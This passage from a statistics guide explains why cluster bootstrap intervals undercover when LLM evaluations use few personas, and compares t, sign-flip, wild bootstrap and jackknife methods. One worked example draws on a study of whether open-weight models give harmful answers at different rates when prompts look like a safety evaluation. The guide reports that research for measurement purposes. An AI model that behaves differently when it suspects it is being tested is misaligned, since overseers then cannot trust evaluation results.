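Owen cites a 2000 proof by McCullagh that no resampling method can estimate this variance exactly, even for the plain mean of a complete grid. For a complete grid with many personas and prompts, Owen's formulas imply that the pigeonhole bootstrap gets the first two terms right and counts the last one three times. Owen regards the result as mildly conservative so long as the remaining noise does not dominate, and suggests that a slightly wide interval may be better than a complicated correction. One such correction subtracts twice the variance estimated by an ordinary row-by-row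 bootstrap, but the result can be negative.

Suppose κ is 20 points in the invented example, so prompts account for 400 of the within-persona variance of 2,025. The prompts then add 400/50 = 8 to the variance of the mean, and the standard error rises from 5.75 to 6.4. The bootstrap over personas alone would still give a standard error of 5.25, while the pigeonhole bootstrap would give about 6.7.

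Ignoring a crossed factor can cause much larger errors in large datasets. In Owen's example of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, resampling individual ratings would underestimate the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,200.

The method extends to more factors. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) gives every level of every factor a random weight and multiplies the weights that apply to each observation. An evaluator with several judges could use this for personas, prompts and judges together. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is also valid for many statistics other than means. However, the proof is for the limit as the number of clusters grows, so it doesn't guarantee validity with as few as six personas.

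If the claim concerns only these 50 prompts, the evaluators can keep the prompts fixed and resample only the personas.

### Eight profiles behind 350 students

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) reports intervals computed both with its personas held fixed and with its personas redrawn. The paper tests an algorithm that learns which of six tutoring styles each student prefers. A language model plays the students from written profiles. In one held-out test, 350 students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each, 8,400 in all, but they follow only eight profiles, including an olympiad student and an engineer with a deadline. The algorithm scored 48 on a scale where 0 means choosing styles at random and 100 means always showing the two best.

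For their main comparisons, Puech and colleagues resampled the random seeds and the students within each profile, keeping all eight profiles in every replicate. The algorithm's shortfall from the ideal was 22.5% smaller than its strongest competitor's, with an interval from 21.2% to 23.8%. They state that this interval is conditional on the evaluated students. It measures uncertainty about the effect on this fixed panel of profiles.

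They report no interval of this kind for the score of 48 itself. With the students fixed, the standard error over random seeds works out at about 0.2 points. When they redrew the profiles as well as the seeds, the 95% range for the score was 40 to 55.

Almost all of that range comes from differences among the eight profile averages. The algorithm averaged 29 for a student retaking the course after failing it, 61 for a humanities graduate, and values in between for the other six profiles. A bootstrap of these eight averages alone gives nearly the same range, so having thousands of questions behind them hardly affects it.

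The algorithm's lead over the competitor is better supported than its score. The algorithm did better under all eight profiles, by between 4 and 23 points. Bootstrapping the eight differences gives a mean lead of about 15 points, with a rough interval from 10 to 19. This supports a claim that the algorithm is better for profiles like these, but the size of the lead is much less certain than the fixed-panel interval suggests.

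Step 4, recomputing the whole statistic, is harder in this study. The algorithm learns from earlier students, so a student's result depends on who came before. Resampling the recorded results doesn't repeat that learning. Puech and colleagues therefore also drew new sets of students and ran the algorithm again on each set:

| Test | Profiles to draw from | Method | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
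| Held-out profiles | 8 | Recorded results redrawn | 48 | 40–55 |
| Held-out profiles | 8 | Algorithm rerun | 55 | 45–64 |
| "Composite" students | 350 | Algorithm rerun | 45 | 42–47 |
| "Quirky" students | 350 | Algorithm rerun | 46 | 43–49 |

Drawing some profiles more than once raised the score for the held-out profiles from 48 to 55. Eight draws with replacement from eight profiles contain only 5.2 different profiles on average, so there are more students per profile and their preferences are easier to learn. Giving repeated profiles separate identifiers can't fix this, because the algorithm responds to the students' choices. Puech and colleagues therefore present 45 to 64 as the spread across such sets of students, not as an unbiased estimate for the original eight profiles.

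In the last two tests, each of the 350 students has their own profile, assembled from a template. The numbers of students and questions are unchanged, but the range shrinks from 19 points to 5 or 6. The template students also differ less from one another, though probably not by enough to explain most of the change.

The range from 40 to 55 is also limited because the panel was hand-picked. A language model drafted the eight profiles and the researchers edited them, so the range shows only how much the score depends on which of these eight the test includes.

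### Bands around a curve

Evaluators often measure a learned effect at several steering strengths or training steps and plot the result as a curve. The bootstrap works as before, except that each draw of a persona includes its whole curve. The percentiles at each point then form a band.

This is a *pointwise band*. Each interval has 95% coverage on its own, but the band contains the entire true curve less often. If a curve had ten points with independent errors, all ten intervals would contain their true values in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of studies. Errors at neighbouring points are usually positively correlated, so the real figure is higher, but still below 95%.

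A *simultaneous band* should contain the whole true curve in 95% of studies. An evaluator needs one when searching along the curve for the first step at which the band excludes zero, because checking several steps makes a false positive more likely. The pointwise interval is enough if the evaluator decided in advance to report the effect at the final training step.

The usual construction starts with the bootstrap standard deviation s(x) at each point x of the curve. For each replicate b, it finds the point where the replicate's curve θ*_b lies farthest from the original estimate θ̂, measured in these standard deviations:

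$$M_b=\max_x \frac{|\theta^*_b(x)-\hat\theta(x)|}{s(x)}$$

If c is the 95th percentile of these maxima, the band at each point is θ̂(x) ± c·s(x). Dividing by s(x) prevents the most variable part of the curve from setting the width everywhere.

The multiplier c depends on how the points vary together. With normally distributed errors, it is 1.96 if all points are perfectly positively correlated and about 2.80 for ten independent points. If the invented effect of 12 were the last point on such a curve, with s = 5.25, its interval would run from 1.7 to 22.3 with c = 1.96 and from −2.7 to 26.7 with c = 2.80.

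Six personas provide very little information for choosing between them. The correlations between points on the curve affect c, and a curve with 20 points has 190 such correlations to estimate from only six curves. Every replicate is a weighted average of those six curves. If some personas in the population respond early in training and then lose the effect, but none of the six does, no replicate will have that shape. As a result, c may be badly wrong, and the standard deviations at individual points are also imprecise. The evaluators can avoid much of this by choosing one summary in advance, such as the final effect or the average along the curve, and computing a single interval for it.

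Plots sometimes shade the spread of the persona values. At the last point of the invented curve, the full range is −6 to 34, and one standard deviation either side of the mean is −2 to 26. This shading shows how much the measured effects differ between personas, whereas a confidence band shows the uncertainty in their mean. With 60 personas and the same standard deviation, a 95% interval for the mean would extend about 3.6 points either side of it. The standard-deviation shading would stay about as wide, and the full range would probably be wider. For six personas, the clearest plot may be one that draws all six curves and marks the interval for the mean separately.

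## Why the bootstrap interval is too narrow when personas are few

The percentile interval for the invented panel, from 2.0 to 22.7, allows for only part of the uncertainty that comes from having just six personas. Evaluators may well miss this, because the interval is almost twice as wide as the naive one. The interval with the t multiplier, which has true 95% coverage if persona effects follow a normal distribution, runs from −2.8 to 26.8. The percentile interval is only 70% as wide and, unlike the t interval, excludes zero.

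### Two causes, worked out for the mean

The bootstrap treats the six observed effects as if they were the whole population. It therefore uses their average squared distance from their own mean, which is 992/6, or 165.3. But a panel's effects tend to lie closer to their own mean than to the population mean, so this figure is too small on average. The sample variance s², 198.4 here, corrects for that by dividing by G − 1 instead of G. The bootstrap makes no such correction, and the variance of its means is

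$$\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{s^2}{G}$$

With six personas the factor is 5/6, which lowers the standard error from 5.75 to 5.25.

The multiplier causes a larger error. An average of several random draws is roughly normal, so the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the bootstrap means lie about 1.96 standard deviations from the centre. That would be the right distance if the evaluators knew the standard error exactly, but they have estimated it from six numbers. In about 18% of panels of six, the estimate is less than two-thirds of the true standard error. Even when it is exactly two-thirds, the percentile interval extends only 1.2 true standard errors either side of the panel mean and contains the population mean just 77% of the time. In other panels the estimate is too high and the interval too wide, but this can't make up for the lost coverage, because coverage can rise at most 5 percentage points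 above 95% and can fall much further below it.

With both causes included, the coverage of a nominal 95% percentile interval is approximately

$$P\left(|t_{G-1}| < 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{G-1}{G}}\right)$$

where t with G − 1 degrees of freedom stands for the panel mean's distance from the truth, in estimated standard errors. For normally distributed persona effects this gives:

| Personas (G) | Width, relative to the t interval | Approximate coverage | False alarms if the true mean effect is zero |
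|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 81% | 19% |
| 6 | 70% | 87% | 13% |
| 8 | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| 16 | 89% | 92% | 8% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% | 7% |

At G = 6, correcting only the variance would raise coverage from 87% to 89%, and correcting only the multiplier would raise it to 93%.

The number of prompts, m, does not appear in the formula. With six personas, adding prompts would usually shorten the interval, but the interval would still contain the population mean in only about 87% of studies.

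### Resamples of the same few personas

The approximation assumes the bootstrap means are spread smoothly, but with very few personas they are not, because there are few distinct resamples if we ignore order. Four personas allow only 35, six allow 462, and eight allow 6,435.

With four personas, there are 256 equally likely ordered draws, and 2.5% of them is 6.4. The lowest persona appears four times in one draw, and three times alongside the second-lowest in four more. These five draws fall short of 6.4, so the next-lowest possible mean sets the lower end of the interval. That mean is either the average of the two lowest effects or a weighted average of the lowest and third-lowest, so the lower end doesn't depend on the highest effect.

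If the panel contained only B, C, D and E, with effects of 2, 8, 14 and 20, the percentile interval would run from 5 to 17. If E's effect were 200 instead of 20, the lower end would still be 5, although evaluators would have far less reason to trust the mean. The lower end of the t interval would drop from −1 to −97. The interval from 5 to 17 is also slightly narrower than the approximation implies, so the true coverage at G = 4 is probably a little below the table's 81%.

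A more important consequence in practice is that the percentile interval excludes zero whenever all the effects in a panel have the same sign, however much the personas differ, because every resample mean then has that sign too. Suppose the true mean effect is zero and each persona's effect is equally likely to be positive or negative. With four personas, this alone produces false alarms in 12.5% of studies, more than twice the 5% that a 95% interval should allow. With six, it produces them in 3.1%.

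Published intervals sometimes rest on so few clusters. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's recommended brands change when the user's persona changes. The researchers measured the overlap between sets of recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1 and resampled prompts, not personas, to get their intervals. They had four prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the persona changed the overlap by −0.20, with an interval from −0.263 to −0.156, and they warn that the interval rests on only four clusters.

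If we widen this interval by the ratio in the table, it runs from about −0.30 to −0.10, and the main finding still holds easily. Jack and colleagues also note that the Sonnet interval narrowly avoids overlapping the one for GPT-5.4 mini at low reasoning effort, which ends at −0.153 and is based on eight prompts. The gap is 0.003. When both intervals are widened, they overlap by about 0.06, so they no longer support the claim that Sonnet responds more strongly to personas.

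#### Kinds of persona that the panel missed

A bootstrap resample can only repeat personas that are already in the panel. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score by 5 points for 90% of personas and by 75 points for the other 10%, so the mean effect is 12 points. A panel of six includes no persona with the 75-point effect in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of studies. In those studies, the six measured effects scatter around 5, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points from noise. Their percentile intervals typically run from about 0 to 10, and roughly four in five miss the true mean. Overall coverage in this population is below 60%, compared with 87% for normally distributed effects.

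The t interval would also often miss, because it is computed from the same six numbers. The evaluators might suspect that strong responders exist, perhaps from earlier work on the same behaviour, but the data would contain no sign of them. With 20 personas, the chance of sampling no strong responders falls to 12%.

When effects are skewed and a few personas contribute much of the mean, a panel without those personas underestimates both the mean and the spread, so the bootstrap interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest off.

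#### Personas with unequal numbers of rows

Evaluators can usually collect the same number of rows for every persona. But the numbers may differ, for instance if the grader fails to score some answers or if the panel comes from logs of real conversations. The mean of all rows then gives more weight to the personas with more rows.

In an extreme case, persona F has 250 of the 300 rows and the other five have ten each. The mean of all rows is 29.6. A third of the resamples leave F out, and their means are all 20 or lower. The resamples that include F all have means above 27, so the bootstrap distribution has two humps with nothing between 20 and 27. In their guide for economists *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) pass on the advice to plot the bootstrap estimates and distrust a distribution with more than one peak. They add that when clusters are unequal, the total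 number of observations also changes from resample to resample, so the resamples imitate the original study less well.

If evaluators instead take the mean of the six persona effects, each persona counts equally, even though F's effect is measured more precisely than the others.

### What simulations have found

The table comes from theory that assumes normal data. Real evaluations have skew, ties and unequal spreads, so simulations are a useful check on the table, although each available simulation differs from a persona panel in some important way.

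Economists met this problem first, in regressions where the clusters were often states or firms. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, report that standard tests that allow for clustering can still produce too many false positives with five to thirty clusters. One of their simulations follows an earlier study by Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan. As MacKinnon and colleagues describe it, researchers add a made-up law to real data, assign it at random and count how often a test detects an effect. Cameron and colleagues found that standard methods gave false positives in 10% of cases instead of the intended 5%, and that a different kind of bootstrap could bring the rate down to 5%.

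Those tests used cluster-robust standard errors, not percentile intervals, so the 10% can't be applied to a persona panel. The made-up laws also applied to only some clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests can go badly wrong when only a few clusters receive a treatment. When just one does, the standard error for the treatment effect can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. A persona check avoids this problem because every persona is tested with both the original and the changed model.

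#### Small language-model evaluations

In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued against using normal approximations for language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and for each value simulated 200 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They computed intervals for every simulated evaluation by several methods, including a percentile bootstrap with 10,000 replicates. In small samples, both the normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than their stated level. With 100 questions, the normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

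For normally distributed data, the figure at that size would be almost 95%. The difference arises because each question is either right or wrong. If a model gets every question right, the bootstrap can redraw only correct answers and gives an interval of zero width. A persona effect is an average over many rows, so it behaves more like a continuous measurement, and the results of Bowyer and colleagues probably overstate the problem for a panel of the same size. Rare behaviours are an exception. If neither version of a model gives a harmful answer under any of the six personas, all six effects are zero and the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero, which doesn't establish that the effect is zero for every user.

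In a second simulation, with the questions grouped into clusters, standard errors corrected for clustering still gave the wrong coverage when there was little data.

#### Real scores, grouped by source

The closest evidence on the cluster bootstrap with language-model data comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026). Qiu drew many small evaluations from a large pool of real scores and checked how often their intervals contained the score for the whole pool.

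One pool came from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Each small evaluation had 100 problems, and only the number of templates they came from varied. The other pool was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu drew evaluations of 40 tasks from it, using the public results of 129 systems.

| Source of the clusters | Clusters | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
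|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic templates | 50 | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic templates | 20 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic templates | 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench repositories | 8 | 91% |
| SWE-bench repositories | 4 | 82% |
| SWE-bench repositories | 2 | 53% |
| SWE-bench repositories | 1 | 0% |

With a single repository, every resample is the same, so the interval shrinks to a point. Coverage with four and eight repositories is within two percentage points of the theoretical 81% and 89%. This agreement is partly luck, because two effects changed coverage in opposite directions. Only ten repositories had enough tasks to be eligible, so draws of eight varied less than draws from a large population would, which raises coverage. But Qiu chose repositories without regard to their size, which shifted the average score by 3 to 4 percentage points and lowers coverage.

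The 85% for ten templates is worse than the 90% that theory gives for ten clusters. Qiu kept the mix of difficulty levels fixed, so the ten templates were split among three levels, with three or four in each. The bootstrap gives only 3/4 of the correct variance for a group of four and 2/3 for a group of three, compared with 9/10 for ten templates drawn from one group. Evaluators who divide a small persona panel into types, such as three experts and three novices, and resample within each type will have the same problem.

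The bootstrap's narrow intervals do not justify treating rows as independent. On the evaluations with ten templates, the interval that treated all 100 problems as independent contained the true value 51% of the time.

Qiu's simulation shows that the shortfall appears in real language-model data, and that its size is about what the theory for normal data predicts when clusters are few. But the clusters were templates and repositories rather than personas, and Qiu measured the score of one model at a time. A learned effect is the difference between two models' scores, and that difference may be more or less skewed than the scores themselves.

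### When a resample breaks the statistic

The mean of six persona effects can be computed for every possible resample, but some other statistics are undefined for certain resamples. If evaluators report the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers divided by the baseline rate, they would have to divide by zero for any resample with no harmful baseline answers. Resamples with very few harmful baseline answers can be worse, because they produce enormous ratios without any error message.

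Burnat and Davidson (2026) faced a version of this problem in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. They presented 20 requests to several models and varied the wording around each one so that it appeared to be part of a safety evaluation, to come from a live user, or to stand alone. They asked, among other things, whether post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, had changed how OLMo-3 responds to the evaluation wording. They had 1,680 answers, 84 for each request, and the requests were the clusters.

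For harmful answers, a regression with standard errors clustered by request gave a p-value of 0.025, meaning that a result at least this extreme would have a 2.5% probability if there were no effect. Burnat and Davidson then ran a cluster bootstrap with 1,000 replicates, dividing each replicate's deviation by that replicate's own standard error, and the p-value rose to 0.18. For refusals, which were much more common, the regression gave 0.050 and the bootstrap gave 0.062.

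The post-trained model gave 48 harmful answers out of 840, and 29 of the 48 came from a single request. About 36% of resamples leave that request out. Some of the remaining resamples contain so few harmful answers that the regression is close to having no solution and its standard error is unstable. Burnat and Davidson dropped the 26 of 1,000 replicates in which the fit failed completely.

Dropping 2.6% of the replicates could distort a 95% percentile interval. The interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so the dropped replicates could make up a whole tail. They are also unlikely to be typical, because a fit tends to fail when one condition has almost no harmful answers, which is also when the estimated effect is most extreme.

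#### Keeping the smaller p-value

Burnat and Davidson treat the regression's 0.025 as their main result for harmful answers and attribute the bootstrap's 0.18 to a known weakness of this bootstrap when events are rare. They have some good arguments. The estimated coefficient was negative in 99.5% of the replicates, and its median, −1.07, was close to the original −0.99. They had also named the regression as their test in advance, so switching to the bootstrap afterwards would have departed from their plan. They report both numbers and present the study as a pilot for one with 480 requests.

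The smaller p-value, 0.025, has the same weakness. Its standard error comes from the formula that became unstable in the resamples, applied to the same 20 requests, one of which supplies most of the post-trained model's harmful answers. The original data are also just one draw of 20 requests, so if a slightly different draw can distort the standard error, there is little reason to trust it in this one. The p-value also relies on the normal distribution. With the t distribution for 20 clusters, it would be about 0.04 before any allowance for rare events.

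The agreement in sign isn't independent support either, since every replicate consists of the same 20 requests. The explanation for the 0.18 is also incomplete. Burnat and Davidson report that a quarter of the bootstrap standard errors were above 0.73, compared with a median of 0.42, but dividing by a larger standard error makes the test statistic smaller. The extreme values must come from replicates with unusually large deviations or small standard errors.

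So neither p-value is very reliable. The data suggest that post-training made harmful answers less likely under the evaluation wording than under the neutral one, at least for these requests, but the evidence is weaker than 0.025 implies. A persona panel can have the same problem if nearly all of the harmful answers come from one persona. Evaluators can check for this by counting how many personas gave at least one harmful answer before running a bootstrap.

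### Is there a safe minimum number of personas?

It would help to know how many personas make the percentile interval reliable. Researchers in other fields use such thresholds for the number of groups. *Psychological mechanisms linking a financial-literacy curriculum to scenario-based financial decision quality*, which reports a trial in four school classes, cites earlier work that found biased standard errors with 50 or fewer groups. Economists sometimes use 50 as well, or 42, which Angrist and Pischke proposed partly as a joke.

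MacKinnon and colleagues reject both numbers. They write that standard cluster-robust tests with t multipliers can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable conditions and unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. In their most extreme example, one cluster contains half of all observations, and the rate of false alarms rises as the other clusters become more numerous, approaching 50% with 201 clusters. Real data can be this unbalanced. For example, about half of all companies incorporated in the United States are incorporated in Delaware. Bowyer and colleagues also avoid naming a sample size at which normal approximations become safe.

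A persona check is one of the more favourable cases for the bootstrap because evaluators can give every persona the same number of rows and test both models under each one, and the statistic is often a simple mean. If the effects are also roughly symmetric, coverage with 20 personas is about 93%, which many evaluators would accept. But coverage with the same number of personas could be much lower if the population contains a few strong responders, and evaluators may not be able to tell from the panel which case applies.

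The sign calculation supports a minimum of six personas, but only when the evidence for an effect is that every persona falls on the same side of zero. With five personas and no true effect, this happens in 6.25% of studies, so treating it as evidence gives a false positive rate above 5%. Six is the smallest number of personas that keeps the rate below 5%. The percentile interval with six personas still gives a false positive in about 13% of studies.

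A fixed minimum can also do harm. Evaluators who need 20 personas and have 12 may be tempted to reword eight of them, which would satisfy the rule without adding independent evidence. A panel below the minimum can also still be informative. If five personas had effects of 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 points, even the t interval would run from about 30 to 34, and few people would doubt that the effect is positive for personas of that kind. Evaluators have to judge the number of personas together with how much their effects vary, how evenly the evidence is spread among them, and how large an effect the claim requires.

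## Intervals and tests that work better with few clusters

Evaluators with only a few personas can still get an interval with about the right coverage if the method accounts for how imprecise a standard error is when estimated from six persona effects. The simplest such method needs only those six effects and a table of the t distribution.

### A t interval on the persona effects

1. Average the rows under each persona, which leaves one effect per persona.
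2. Divide the standard deviation of these G effects by √G to get the standard error.
3. Multiply it by the t value for G − 1 degrees of freedom, and go that far either side of the mean.

In the invented panel, the standard error of 5.75 points and the t value of 2.57 give an interval from −2.8 to 26.8 points. Unlike the percentile interval, this one includes zero. The matching test of a zero mean effect gives p = 0.091.

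Reducing 300 rows to six persona effects leaves the mean unchanged when each persona has the same number of rows. It also removes the need to model how rows under one persona depend on each other, because whatever they share is already in that persona's effect.

Using the t distribution assumes normally distributed observations with equal variances, but the variances can differ, for instance when some personas have fewer rows. Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, proposed estimating the quantity of interest separately in each group and applying an ordinary t test to the estimates. They relied on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely, which shows that for independent normal observations with unequal variances, the test's false positive rate doesn't exceed the significance level when that level is 5% or lower. Ritzwoller, Romano and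 Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, give the exact limits of this guarantee, which holds for any number of groups at levels up to 8.3% and for 2 to 14 groups at levels up to 10%.

The test can have low power. If one persona's effect is so noisy that it swamps the rest, the t statistic comes out close to 1 or −1 whatever the data, and the test almost never detects an effect.

Normality is the harder assumption to satisfy. In Ibragimov and Müller's setting, each group has many observations, and averaging them makes the group's estimate roughly normal. In a persona panel, averaging over many prompts makes the noise within each persona roughly normal, but it does not make the differences between personas normal. Those differences account for most of the variance in the invented panel.

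Skewed differences can make a t test produce too many false positives. Müller (2019), in *Inference for the Mean*, reports that with 50 observations, a 5% t test rejected a true hypothesis 5.1% of the time for normal data and 10.0% of the time for lognormal data, which have a long right tail. A bootstrapped version of the test lowered the lognormal rate only to 7.9%.

In the earlier population, where 90% of personas have an effect of 5 points and 10% have an effect of 75, a t interval from six personas would contain the true mean of 12 in about 69% of studies. That is better than the percentile interval's coverage of less than 60%, but still far below 95%.

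The t interval also extends to comparisons between two groups of personas, such as experts and novices. *Inference with Few Heterogeneous Clusters* (Ibragimov and Müller, 2016) shows how to compare two small sets of cluster estimates with a two-sample t statistic.

### Flipping signs

The *sign-flip test* replaces normality with a weaker assumption, symmetry. Suppose the true mean effect is zero and persona effects are distributed symmetrically around it. Then an effect of 34 points was exactly as likely as one of −34, and the same is true for every other persona. The evaluators can therefore work out what else could have happened:

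1. Write down the sizes of the six effects without their signs: 6, 2, 8, 14, 20 and 34.
2. Attach plus and minus signs in every possible way. Six personas give 2⁶ = 64 patterns.
3. Compute the mean for each pattern.
4. Count the patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Their share is the p-value.

The observed pattern has a minus sign only on persona A's 6, and its mean is 12. Only two patterns have a higher mean, the one with every sign positive (14) and the one with a minus sign only on persona B's 2 (13.3). Reversing all the signs in each of these three patterns gives three more that are equally far from zero, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.094. This is almost the same as the 0.091 from the t test.

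If the persona effects are independent and symmetric, the test never exceeds its stated error rate, however few personas there are. Ritzwoller and colleagues illustrate the test with household outcomes recorded before and after a policy change, which have the same structure as results from a baseline and a changed model. They add that the test is approximately valid without symmetry when the sample is large, but this helps little with six personas.

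The p-value also has a floor. Even if all effects have the same sign, that pattern and its mirror image always count, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

$$\frac{2}{2^G}$$

which is 0.0625 for five personas and 0.031 for six. Five personas can therefore never reach 0.05, and six can do so only if all six effects have the same sign.

Evaluators can turn the test into an interval by *test inversion*. They subtract a candidate value from every effect, run the test, and keep the candidate if the test does not reject it. With six personas, the test rejects at the 5% level only when all the differences have the same sign, which happens when the candidate lies below every persona effect or above every one. The 95% interval is therefore the full range of the persona effects, from −6 to 34. (Its actual coverage is 96.9%, because the next possible level is below 95%.) The 90% interval runs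 from 1 to 24, close to the 90% t interval of 0.4 to 23.6. Both 90% intervals are slightly wider than the nominal 95% percentile interval.

Ritzwoller and colleagues report that the t test becomes too conservative when the variances of the cluster estimates differ a lot. In simulations of this case, the sign-flip test had considerably more power than the t test.

Symmetry is a weaker assumption than normality, but both fail in the population with 10% strong responders. An effect of 75 there lies 63 points above the mean of 12, but no persona's effect lies 63 points below it. The sign-flip interval from a panel of six would contain the true mean in about 78% of studies. This is higher than the t interval's 69%, mostly because the sign-flip interval is so wide.

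### The wild cluster bootstrap

Sometimes the quantity of interest is a coefficient in a regression. The evaluators might have used different prompts for different personas and want to adjust for prompt length, for example. The *wild cluster bootstrap*, which Cameron and colleagues introduced for few clusters in 2008, extends sign-flipping to this situation. It keeps every persona in every replicate and randomises the residuals, the parts of the scores that the regression leaves unexplained:

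1. Fit the regression with the hypothesis imposed, for instance with a mean effect of exactly zero.
2. For each persona, draw +1 or −1 with equal probability, and multiply all of that persona's residuals by it.
3. Add the new residuals to the fitted values from step 1, and fit the full regression to the result.
4. Repeat for all sign patterns, or for many random ones. The p-value is the share of replicates in which the coefficient lands at least as far from the hypothesised value as the original did.

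For a simple mean, the wild bootstrap is the same as the sign-flip test. If the hypothesis is that the mean effect is zero and the regression contains nothing else, the residuals are the rows themselves. Changing the sign of every row under one persona changes the sign of that persona's effect, so the 64 replicates are the 64 sign patterns and p is again 0.094. *Inference with few treated units*, a 2025 econometrics paper, proves a similar equivalence for studies in which only a few units receive a treatment. It also requires the wild bootstrap to impose the hypothesis, as step 1 does here.

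#### Six-point weights

This method has the same minimum p-value because it uses the same signs. Matthew Webb proposed avoiding this limit by drawing each persona's multiplier from six values instead of two: ±√1.5, ±1 and ±√0.5, each with probability 1/6. Five personas then have 6⁵ = 7,776 possible patterns instead of 32.

For the earlier panel of five, with effects of 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 points, the sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.0625. Using Webb's weights and dividing each replicate's mean by its own standard error gives p = 6/7,776, or about 0.0008. An ordinary t test gives roughly 0.000001. The data are the same, so the p-values differ only because the methods make different assumptions. Most readers would accept the smaller values for this panel, but that requires assuming more than symmetry.

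#### When the number of clusters stays small

Mathematical justifications of the wild cluster bootstrap used to assume that the number of clusters grows without limit, although economists were applying it to as few as five. Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021), in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, instead kept the number of clusters fixed and let the number of observations in each one grow. They proved that the test then keeps its stated error rate under these main conditions:

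- The clusters are independent, and observations within a cluster depend on each other weakly enough for their averages to become normal.
- No cluster is dramatically larger than the others.
- The explanatory variables behave similarly in every cluster. Their variances and correlations may differ between clusters only by an overall scale, and the variable of interest must relate to the control variables in the same way everywhere.
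- The analyst uses the two-point weights and imposes the hypothesis when computing the residuals. The proof does not carry over to Webb's weights.

Their result applies to a coefficient that is not divided by its standard error. With that division, the false alarm rate can exceed its stated level by up to 1/2^(G−1), which is 0.8 percentage points with eight clusters and 3.1 points with six. A nominal 5% test with six clusters could therefore give a false alarm up to 8.1% of the time.

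In simulations with a nominal rate of 10%, the test rejected a true hypothesis 9.3% to 10.2% of the time in a design that met the conditions and had five to eight clusters. Replacing the two-point weights with Mammen's scheme raised the rate to between 12% and 15%. The test did worse in designs that broke the similarity condition, and in one with five clusters the rate was 39%.

Persona panels easily meet some of these conditions because evaluators can give every persona the same prompts. But the theorem also requires the coefficient to be the same in every cluster, and in the invented panel the effects clearly vary (τ is about 12.6 points). Canay and colleagues point out that varying coefficients violate their assumptions, and that applying Ibragimov and Müller's t test or the sign-flip test directly to fixed clusters has the same limitation.

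For a simple mean, the sign-flip argument still works if the evaluators draw personas at random and the personas' deviations from the population mean are symmetric. Random sampling makes those deviations part of the random error. A regression with control variables has no such guarantee.

Evaluators can often avoid the problem by fitting the regression separately under each persona. To measure how the effect changes with steering strength, for example, they can estimate one slope per persona and compute a t interval from the six slopes. This fails for features that never vary within a persona, such as the described user's age. A regression on age has six data points, one per persona, whichever bootstrap the evaluators choose.

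In their guide for economists, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including the wild cluster bootstrap, with the null hypothesis imposed, among the methods used in most clustered regressions. They find that it usually performs better than resampling whole clusters, though it works only for regression models.

### Jackknife standard errors for unequal clusters

The *jackknife* computes a standard error by leaving out one persona at a time. If θ̂ is the estimate from the full panel and θ̂₍g₎ is the estimate without persona g, then

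$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\hat\theta_{(g)}-\hat\theta\big)^2$$

For the mean of the six persona effects, this gives 5.75 again. The jackknife becomes useful when clusters are unequal.

In the earlier extreme case, persona F has 250 of the 300 rows and the mean of all rows is 29.6. Leaving out F lowers the mean to 7.6, while leaving out any other persona changes it by less than 1.3 points. The jackknife standard error is 20.2, compared with 4.5 from the cluster-robust formula that most statistical software uses by default.

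Neither standard error is accurate. If τ and σ have the values estimated earlier, the true standard error of this pooled mean is about 10.8. The default formula gives too low a value because F has so much weight that it pulls the pooled mean towards its own effect. F's deviation from that mean then looks small, although F is the largest source of uncertainty. The jackknife compares the pooled mean with its value when F is left out, which here gives too high a standard error. Weighting the six persona effects equally is better, because the true standard error is then about 7.4 under the same assumptions.

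Some real datasets have clusters this unequal. *Linear Regression* (2026) describes industrial data from the Indian state of Maharashtra, with industries as the clusters. Of the 162 clusters, 17 contain more than 500 units each, while 56 contain 25 or fewer. A panel built from logs of real conversations could be similarly unequal, because a few users may write most of the messages.

In *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) cite theoretical work by Hansen suggesting that the jackknife version is generally more reliable and more conservative than the default formula. They also build the jackknife into the wild cluster bootstrap. In their simulations, the new versions did better than the old ones, sometimes by a wide margin when cluster sizes varied greatly.

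*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the wild cluster bootstrap with two-point weights can fail even as the number of clusters grows without limit, if the cluster totals have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. Persona effects can't have infinite variance when scores lie between 0 and 100%, but totals over logged conversations can come close to it when a few users dominate them.

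A better standard error also needs the right multiplier. *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference* (2026) makes this point about a diagnostic for economic studies that compares estimates with a normal threshold. With few clusters, analysts may prefer a t or bootstrap test, but each has its own rejection rule, so its standard error can't simply be put into the normal formula.

### Studentized and BCa bootstraps

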